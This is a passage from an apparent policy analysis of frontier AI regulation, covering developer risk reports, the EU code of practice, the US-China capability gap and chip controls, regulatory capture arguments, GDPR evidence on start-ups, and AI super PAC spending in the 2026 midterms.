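Outside reviews come closer to showing what companies do. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined the company's February 2026 risk report. METR says the risk report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Someone who read only the public documents, as Stelling and colleagues did, could not have judged that evidence.

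Anthropic also assesses models that it has not released, which the SAFE AI Act would require of everyone. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses the company's August report, in which an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz complains that the report covered events only to July 15, a month earlier, which he thinks is now quite a long time. At the pace METR measured, time horizons grow by about a fifth in a month. Such a report is therefore feasible to write but much harder to keep current.

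Anthropic has promoted safety reports for years and wants the law to require them, so it is not a typical developer. Its practice shows that a wealthy company can do this work, but not how quickly a reluctant competitor could catch up.

### Who signed the European code

The final code let developers say which duties they could accept. Signing was voluntary, but a company that refused still had to obey the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. About two dozen companies had signed by the start of August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

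| Company | Decision in summer 2025 | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral | Signed the whole code | None that kept them from signing |
| Google | Signed the whole code | Feared conflicts with copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Considered the rest harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach |
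| Meta | Refused | Saw legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the AI Act |

None of the large Chinese developers was on the list.

The signatures help test claims that the rules are infeasible, because a company takes a legal risk when it promises regulators something it cannot do. The largest American developers accepted fairly detailed requirements for evaluation, security and incident reporting, as did Mistral, a much smaller French company. xAI signed only the chapter with the most demanding technical work, so technical difficulty is unlikely to be why it objected to the others. A signature doesn't prove that a company does the work well, and the AI Office could not impose fines until August 2026.

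Google's concern about trade secrets is valid, but METR's arrangement with Anthropic shows one way to reduce the risk. Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty also deserves an answer, since a company can be able to perform a duty and still not know how much a regulator will demand. Clearer guidance would fix that without any scientific progress.

Meta's other argument, that the code asked for more than the Act required, is about what regulators are entitled to demand. Fourteen months after refusing a code that generally calls for independent outside evaluators, Meta agreed at the White House to hire an external auditor. That agreement was much easier to accept because it has no penalties and no deadline for completing the audit. Meta was evidently able to work with outside assessors but did not want to do so on the European Commission's terms.

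## Whether rules cost a country its lead

Many opponents of frontier rules argue that the rules would mostly help China. In their view, rules slow a country's own developers while foreign rivals continue at full speed, so the country's lead shrinks and it loses income and security. Kahn reports that Sacks objected to an approval agency partly because China "will not adopt the same constraints". Europe has little lead to lose, so companies there make the related argument that strict rules drive developers away and keep new products out.

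Each step may be true of some rules but not others. SB 53 doesn't make anyone wait for approval, so it can hardly make the US lose its lead, but a licensing system with long queues might. How much damage such a system could do depends on the size of the lead and what else sustains it.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single capabilities index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the US. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April.

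Estimates diverged in July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

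The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) disagrees in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and shows how much the answer depends on the measure. One measure is how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3. Another is how long Moonshot will need to match the best American model, which for this calculation was Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April.

| Measure | Months behind the US |
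|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, weighted toward agents and short coding tasks, looking back | About 1.5 |
| Epoch AI's index, looking back | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI's index, looking ahead | About 8.6 |

The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more reliable.

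Kimi K3 was also much weaker at hacking than at building websites. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to exploit one to run code of its choice, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

Some news reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that it was around 3% by October. These percentages are differences in test scores, and they don't convert into months. If both countries' models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores will be close no matter how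 long the last few points take to gain.

American developers have also advanced since July. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index, while scaling01's preliminary estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about 155.5. At the pace scaling01 measured for Moonshot, 13.8 points a year, the company would need about nine months to close the gap. Most of this evidence fits an American lead of four to nine months in general capability.

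### How much of the lead depends on chips

The US has roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, according to a figure Abiri cites. Chinese developers have made up for part of this gap by renting Nvidia chips in other countries and by training their models on answers from stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. Both became harder in 2026. American companies improved their defenses against distillation, and since November 19 a US rule has required licenses for much of the overseas computing.

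The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of those defenses. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's figure is a worst-case forecast. But an extra six months per model would be several times as long as the 30-day reviews that American developers complained about in June.

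Abiri doubts that chip controls can preserve a lead for long. After earlier restrictions, Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing power abroad and learned to train models more efficiently. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 using a less powerful chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Z.ai is now trying something similar with GLM-5.4, which it released in late November. The model has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times as large.

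The US government can therefore influence the lead by affecting developers in either country. If a safety rule delays American developers by one month and chip controls delay Chinese developers by three, the lead grows by two months. It would have grown by three months without the safety rule, but the example still makes it hard to argue that any delay to American developers would put China ahead.

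### China's own rules

Chinese developers face a government check before release, although Sacks is right that China has not adopted American-style frontier rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to file details of their algorithms, and many must pass a security assessment. Their products must also respect "core socialist values". Abiri notes that regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules to support the industry. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

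The rules mostly concern what a chatbot may tell the public and leave companies largely free to develop models internally. A Chinese developer may therefore have to wait in the kind of queue Sacks fears, but not have to plan for a model that escapes its control. Experts disagree about the overall burden. Abiri cites one who calls the rules "quite heavy-handed" and another, Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage.

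China's draft export controls of October 2026 have a different purpose. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of some models overseas. Foreigners could still use those models through websites and apps, and already public technology would be exempt. Chinese companies might lose some foreign business, but the controls would not slow research in China.

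An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could remove the problem by slowing both sides. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". He gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) points out in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Until the governments agree on something specific, American legislators have to assume that Chinese developers will develop AI as fast as their chips allow.

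### A month's delay against a seven-month lead

The table compares several actual or proposed delays with Epoch AI's average gap of seven months and its minimum of four.

| Delay | Length | Share of a seven-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two models offline in June 2026 | 18 days | 8% | 15% |
| Review under the president's June order | Up to 30 days | 14% | 25% |
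| Amodei's proposed wait before a model may help improve the next | Up to 90 days | 42% | 74% |
| China's security assessment of Baidu's ERNIE | About 6 months | 86% | 150% |

A 30-day review would leave most of the lead intact even on the less favorable estimate, but a six-month review could erase it. The comparison is crude because delaying a model's release is different from delaying the development of the next one.

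If every American model waits 30 days for release while its developer keeps working, the tenth model comes out 30 days late, just like the first. A rule that interrupts development can add a new delay each time. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every six months and a 60-day wait stretches that to eight months. After two years it will have finished three generations instead of four and will be six months behind where it would have been, a loss of nearly the whole American lead if Chinese developers keep their pace.

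Rules that delay American releases might not end the country's lead, because they would also delay developers that learn from American models by distillation. Those developers cannot start until they have access to the models. The size of this effect is unknown, because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they rely on distillation.

Public rankings also leave out finished but unreleased models. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 looked so strong in July partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back better models while the legal situation was uncertain. If so, the restrictions narrowed the gap between the two countries' available products much more than the gap in what their developers could do. Income depends more on the first gap and security more on the second. scaling01 also suggests that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the true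 gap, so developers may already accept a delay of that size without a law.

The lost income depends on price as well as quality. Axios reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on a general text leaderboard while costing 40% less. Some customers would switch to a model like that even if American releases were never late.

Unpredictable rules can also drive away foreign customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning when the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June. It advises such countries to negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a backup. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a sudden American restriction can send customers to the Chinese developers it was meant to keep behind.

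### Whether developers leave

Companies have often warned that they will leave places with strict rules. In May 2023, while legislators were negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU. OpenAI stayed, and two years later it signed the whole European code of practice. According to Abiri, OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that companies decide where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance".

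More recently, no frontier developer seems to have left California because of SB 53 in the eleven months since the law took effect. But this is weak evidence about stricter laws, because SB 53 costs large developers little. Leaving would also achieve little, since the law covers frontier developers headquartered outside California too. A company trying to escape it would also have to give up its Californian customers, and even that might not be enough.

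Britain shows that technology companies may want to leave a country for reasons other than frontier AI rules. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, explain that the British government took a light-touch approach and, unlike the EU, did not regulate frontier development. Even without such rules, 43% of British founders in a survey by the start-up network Tech Nation, which Abiri cites, said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation pointed to shortages of specialist talent and of capital for growing companies.

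### Products that reached Europe late

The evidence that companies withhold products is much stronger. Several well-known AI products reached the EU months after the US, but the AI Act was not the main reason for any of these delays.

| Product | Delay in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Almost 4 months | Privacy law: the Irish regulator wanted more information |
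| Meta AI assistant, 2023–2025 | About 18 months | Privacy law: a dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that process images, from 2024 | Withheld from European companies | Mainly privacy law; Meta called European regulation unpredictable |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024–2025 | About 5 months | Competition law: Apple objected to sharing features with rivals |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator, 2024–2025 | Under 3 months | Unclear; Britain waited too |

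The disputes over the first four products concerned privacy law or the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after these disputes had started. Companies may have been more cautious because they knew the Act was coming, but repealing it would not have settled Meta's dispute over personal data or Apple's over sharing features.

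These delays still disadvantage Europeans, and they support the industry's general point that legal uncertainty keeps products out of a market. They are weaker evidence about frontier safety rules, because a developer can usually test a model for dangerous capabilities once and sell it everywhere, whereas a rule about personal data or sharing features with rivals may require a different product for Europe.

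### Why Europe trails in AI

European industry groups think Europe's own rules have left it unable to compete for the lead in AI. In their March 2026 statement, DIGITALEUROPE and the other associations estimated that complying with regulation costs the EU economy around €500 billion a year. They warned that overlapping paperwork could delay new products and that the AI Act could cut small companies' profits by 30% to 40%. On this view, compliance takes up money and engineers that might otherwise have built a European rival to OpenAI.

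The €500 billion covers all regulation, so it doesn't measure the cost of frontier rules alone. The associations also cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which estimated that the EU needs an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year. Even if Europe eliminated all compliance costs and invested the savings, it would still be at least €250 billion short of that estimate.

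Anu Bradford, a law professor whose work Abiri summarizes, instead blames shallow capital markets split along national lines, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. She accepts that digital regulation is costly, especially for small companies. Energy is another explanation. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters for data centers because they run day and night.

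Comparisons between countries also suggest that regulation is not the main reason a country falls behind. Britain had looser AI rules than the EU, but its most successful AI company, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. China had binding rules on generative AI two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, yet its developers are the closest rivals to the American ones. The US and China both have large amounts of computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the two countries control about 90% of the world's capacity for developing and running frontier models, while the cost of training a leading model multiplies by two to three and a half every year.

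A shortage of capital and computing therefore explains Europe's lack of a frontier developer better than regulation does. Regulation more plausibly explains slow adoption, as with the manufacturer who gave up an AI camera because of the paperwork. The causes can also reinforce each other, because investors have less reason to fund a European developer if they expect Europe's rules to get stricter.

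### Whether the rules reach foreign developers

Supporters of regulation have a good reply to the claim that rules burden only domestic companies. The EU's duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, so a Chinese company that sells there has to comply too. A large market can therefore protect its own companies from less regulated competitors within that market, though not elsewhere. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks the EU's "market-shaping power".

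This works best when a developer sells access to a model through its own servers and wants to keep its customers. It works badly for open-weight models, which people can download without paying the developer or telling it where they are. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on July 27, eleven days after it announced the model. No regulator could recall downloaded copies, even though UK AISI and CAISI found in tests that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

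The American state laws have another gap, because their heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In a separate assessment, CAISI (2026) put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. The company's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would pass the threshold in 2028 and face the heavier duties in 2029, provided its models used enough computing to be covered. The EU has no revenue test, but a company with few European customers has little to lose by ignoring a fine.

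Governments have some control over who runs these models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. Few people own a computer that can run it, so most users will rely on a hosting company. A country could require those companies to test the model, add safeguards and watch for misuse. The rule would apply equally to American and Chinese open-weight models, but it would not stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group with its own chips.

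## Whether rules protect the largest companies

Critics use "regulatory capture" for two nearly opposite complaints about AI companies. The first is that large developers ask for expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them, which is what Sacks says about Anthropic. The second is that large developers lobby until the rules require very little of anyone, which is what safety groups say about much of the industry. A law that costs little to follow can't shut out many rivals, so evidence that a law is weak supports the second complaint and undermines the first.

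*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture by industry because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and many of those people work for the companies the law would cover.

### Two theories of capture

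In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. A rule that moves money from millions of consumers to a few companies gives each company a strong reason to lobby and each consumer almost no reason to object. Stigler thought industries would most want control over who may enter the market. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided what routes American airlines could fly and had not let a new major airline start up since the board's creation in 1938.

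Stigler's theory works best when the companies in an industry want the same thing and the public isn't paying attention. Amodei wants to regulate AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. That agency checks whether aircraft are safe but does not decide how many airlines the market needs, which the Civil Aeronautics Board did in Stigler's airline example. A power to block dangerous models would carry the risk Stigler described mainly if officials could use it to choose between competitors.

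Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule it also has to obey. The rule must hurt its rivals more, and the company must gain more from the resulting extra sales or higher prices than it spends on compliance.

Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A start-up with $100 million in sales and $10 million in profit would start losing money and close. If a large competitor took over all its sales and kept 30 cents of each dollar, it would earn an extra $30 million, or $10 million more than it spent on compliance. It would have a good reason to support the rule. If the rule exempted the start-up, the large company would still pay $20 million but would gain no customers.

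The first charge therefore depends heavily on whom a law exempts. The second holds only if companies can change a bill's text or an agency's decisions without voters, rivals or other lobbyists stopping them.

### Who falls under the state laws

California, New York and Illinois impose their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The table applies both tests to real companies.

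| Company | Yearly revenue | Training compute | Duties under the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Far above $500 million | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Far above, since rockets and satellites count too | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties |
| Anthropic | A rate of about $65 billion in August 2026 | Most 2026 models below; its largest may be above | Heavier duties if any model is above |
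| Google | Far above | Not disclosed | Heavier duties if any model is above |
| Z.ai | $105 million in 2025 | Not disclosed | Lighter duties at most |
| Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that raised billions before selling a product | Little or none in 2025 | Not disclosed | Lighter duties at most |
| Lovable, a start-up that builds software with other companies' models | Makes no difference | Has no known frontier model | None |

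A company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can probably afford the lighter duties. In *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, Gluck notes that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, whatever its revenue. The report includes basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a company can put them in the model card it would publish anyway. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents.

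Companies just above the revenue threshold have more reason to complain. If the heavier duties cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year, but about 0.015% for one earning $65 billion. Z.ai could be just above the threshold by the end of the decade. The state laws therefore protect start-ups well but could give the biggest developers an advantage over medium-sized ones.

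New York adds a fee for large developers. According to Gluck, they must share the cost of running the state's program, and cannot develop or operate a frontier model there without a current filing. If the state divided a $10 million budget equally among five developers, each would pay $2 million, and the smallest would pay the largest share of its revenue. A fee proportional to revenue would avoid this.

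The first charge is easier to make against Europe, because its 10^25 FLOP threshold has no revenue test. Mistral, the French developer that signed the whole code of practice, is subject to the same law as competitors many times its size.

### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply

The dispute between Sacks and Amodei intensified in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn reports that Sacks repeated his accusation of regulatory capture. In Sacks's view, Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-weight competitors.

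Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He pointed out that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also said that AI tends to concentrate economic power even without regulation, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power.

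The state laws already passed do contain exemptions, so Amodei's argument is more convincing for those laws. Anthropic also competes with Google, which has far more revenue and could absorb a fixed cost more easily. By supporting a rule meant to favor the company best able to pay, Anthropic would often be helping Google.

But Sacks could make a stronger argument based on what companies already do. Anthropic already writes detailed risk reports and lets outsiders review them. A law requiring both would cost Anthropic little and could cost a less careful competitor much more, even one of the same size. This fits Salop and Scheffman's condition. The argument still cannot establish Anthropic's motive, because a sincere supporter of safety would also propose a law based on the practices it considers good.

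Anthropic's June proposal would also cover some newcomers that the state laws mostly exempt. A developer that had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent at least $1 billion a year on AI research would be covered even if it had no revenue. An early-stage start-up would still be exempt, but a well-funded laboratory trying to overtake Anthropic might not be. Covering such a laboratory makes sense for safety, because it could build a dangerous model before it sold anything. This is also the part of the proposal that most plausibly gives Anthropic a commercial advantage.

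### Open-weight developers and companies that build on other models

An exemption spares a small company its own compliance costs, but doesn't protect it from the effects of costs imposed on its supplier. Most AI start-ups rent a model from a large developer or download an open-weight one, so a law could hurt them even if it doesn't apply to them.

Salop and Scheffman's argument applies here too, because a company can weaken its rivals by making something they depend on more expensive or harder to get. Suppose a large developer stopped publishing weights because the law made publication too risky. A start-up that had used those weights for free might have to rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. If that cost $3 million a year, the law would have added $3 million to the large developers' annual sales, and no official estimate of compliance costs would include the start-up's expense.

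Whether a rule discourages companies from releasing open-weight models depends on what it requires. California's law imposes the same reporting duties whether or not a developer publishes its weights, and it doesn't require anyone to recall downloaded copies. Companies that only have to publish plans and test results have little reason to stop releasing open-weight models. A law that made developers liable for whatever other people did with a published model would give them much more reason to stop, because they can't monitor people who run downloaded copies the way they can monitor users of a closed model.

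An approval system would fall somewhere in between. An official deciding whether to approve an open-weight model knows that nobody can reverse the decision. A cautious official might reasonably approve a closed model and reject an equally capable open one. Developers of closed models would then gain, even if nobody designed the law to favor them.

Amodei told his critics that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He also argued that open weights only partly prevent the concentration of power, because people still need a lot of computing to run the models. That is true of the largest models, but open weights still give a start-up more choice of suppliers. If it can afford to rent computers, it can run an open model with any of a dozen hosting companies, whereas it would have to buy a closed model from a single developer.

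Companies that modify someone else's model have a different problem, because California and New York count the original training run plus later modifications toward the threshold. If a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^23 to adapt it, the total is above the 10^26 threshold. On a strict reading, the start-up would become a frontier developer after doing 0.05% of the computation. Legislators probably did not want this, and a court or regulator might well reject that reading.

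The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are clearer. They generally treat a company as the developer of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The start-up in this example would have to use about 6.7 × 10^25 operations on the modification before it took on a developer's duties. American legislators could adopt the same rule by adding one sentence to a bill.

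### What Europe's privacy law did to smaller firms

People who worry about start-ups often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, from Google to a student with a mobile game. Economists have since studied its effects on apps, investment and competition.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, because developers find it hard to predict which apps will succeed. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated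 that the law would eventually reduce the value consumers got from apps by 32%.

Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue in *Response* that Google caused much of this decline. From late 2017 it announced and carried out a large purge of outdated and poor-quality apps. Its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, close to what it had lost before. The original study had no comparison group unaffected by the law, so it could not easily separate the law's effect from the purge's.

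This is a serious objection to the headline figure, but it doesn't show that the law had no effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. A purge by Google would not explain those answers. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate how many gave up.

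Investment in young companies seems to have fallen too. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in Europe with those in the US and the rest of the world before and after the law. European companies received fewer deals and less money, especially if they were new, relied on data or sold to consumers. Legislators passed the law in 2016, but most of the change came after it took effect in 2018.

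The size of the fall is less certain. The research's sponsor reported in a PR Newswire release that there were 26.1% fewer monthly deals and 33.8% less money per deal, which together would mean that total investment fell by about half. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, gave the published version's figure for the drop as 36%. The comparison with the US could also exaggerate Europe's loss. If one deal moved from Berlin to Boston, Europe would lose one deal, but the gap between Europe and the US would grow by two.

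The best evidence about large companies comes from *Privacy and Market Concentration*, in which Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the tools that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside suppliers of these tools for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the large suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the advantage of Google and Facebook. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted longer among advertising suppliers.

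These studies are a reasonable warning against strict rules for every AI company, but they are much weaker evidence against laws that cover only a handful. The GDPR reached hundreds of thousands of app developers, many of whom earned very little from each app, while the state frontier laws exempt almost all developers that small. The GDPR also reduced income, because apps and websites could no longer use personal data as freely for targeted advertising. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. Requiring a company to publish a safety framework doesn't remove a source of income in this way.

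The website study suggests one problem that exemptions won't solve. Websites kept large suppliers partly because those suppliers seemed safer. A hospital or bank buying an AI system might likewise prefer a developer with a certified auditor's report to an exempt start-up without one. The start-up could pay for an audit voluntarily, but it would then spend the money the exemption was supposed to save. A cheaper, simpler audit for small developers would help more than a complete exemption.

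### How companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to study the second charge in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as capture in the US and how companies might bring them about. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favored some goals over others. They were less concerned about strict rules that shut out competitors.

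| Channel of influence | Experts who identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Status, when officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Direct lobbying is only one entry in this list, so counting lobbyists would miss much of the influence the experts described. But the study records only what 17 experts believed, so it can't show how often companies changed a policy or whether the changes made it worse. A developer that tells an official a test doesn't work may be managing information, but it may also be right.

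Research on other industries provides harder evidence. Jason and Susan Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) compared public comments on more than 30 proposed federal rules with the final versions (cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). Agencies tended to change the rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not other groups. New York's new AI office can write some rules itself, so it will need to hear from people other than developers.

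*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also casts doubt on the idea that large technology companies usually want barriers to entry. It finds that in recent decades they have rarely lobbied for new regulation to keep out competitors, although they have often used existing rules to their advantage. Anthropic's lobbying for binding rules would then be an exception. The lobbying by a16z and CCIA that softened New York's bill fits the usual pattern better.

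### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies once spent fairly little on politics. OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic disclosed $720,000. Two networks of super PACs spent far more in the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two super PAC networks disagreed about regulation, and each supported candidates from both parties.

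| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | a16z's founders, with $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending on Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

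*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Even with the condition, Anthropic's gift could indirectly help campaigns, because money that pays for a group's other work can free up other donations for them.

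In June's Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had therefore defeated a legislator who regulated AI, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores believes the money drew more attention to AI as a political issue. Even so, other legislators may remember that he faced more than $8 million in hostile spending because he co-wrote a state AI law.

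After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

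Candidates had also started to attack their opponents for being backed by AI money. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable. One advertisement in North Carolina attacked a Republican for her support from AI super PACs. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, so it has reason to emphasize such advertisements, but Sledge's spending figures also suggest that the industry had noticed the backlash.

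The election results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats won both houses of Congress by a wide margin, and most Republicans supported by an AI network lost, regardless of which network it was. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though he expects the new Congress to be much more likely to pass strong AI laws. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

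Money spent in safe seats can still buy influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how the cryptocurrency industry backs candidates who are certain to win, partly to reward their loyalty. A senator who didn't need the help may take the donor's call anyway. The effect would show up in committee votes and amendments over the next two years rather than in November's results.

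Stigler's theory helps to explain why the campaign went badly for Leading the Future. The AI industry was divided, with its companies and executives funding both sides, and the public was following the campaign. Those conditions are unlikely to hold when officials choose a technical standard for an audit or decide how to calculate training compute, because few voters will follow those decisions and the companies may agree about them.

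### Which designs invite which kind of capture

Exempting smaller developers spares start-ups the burden of the rules, but if a law covers only five or ten companies, they have the money to lobby and are few enough to coordinate easily. The exempt companies have little reason to object if the large ones weaken the rules.

| Design | Risk of shutting out rivals | Risk of weakened rules |
|---|---|---|
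| The same duties for every developer | High, because costs fall hardest on small firms | Lower, because more companies are involved and their interests differ |
| Duties only above a revenue or spending line | Low for start-ups, higher for companies just past the line | Higher, because a few companies have most at stake |
| Safety frameworks written by each developer | Low | High, because developers choose what they promise |
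| Evaluators hired by the developer | Moderate, if large companies book most of the experts | High, because a lenient evaluator may win more business |
| Government approval before release | High, if officials have wide discretion or long queues | Moderate, because companies advise on the tests |

Legislators can reduce both risks by making duties grow with a company's size. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did this with two tiers, which is better than a single threshold at $500 million. Fees that rise smoothly with revenue would be better still.

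Thresholds also need to be kept up to date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls them imperfect but often necessary, and recommends ways of changing both what they measure and the number. As computing gets cheaper, any compute threshold without a revenue or spending test will cover smaller companies, so large developers could benefit from an outdated law just by not asking for changes.

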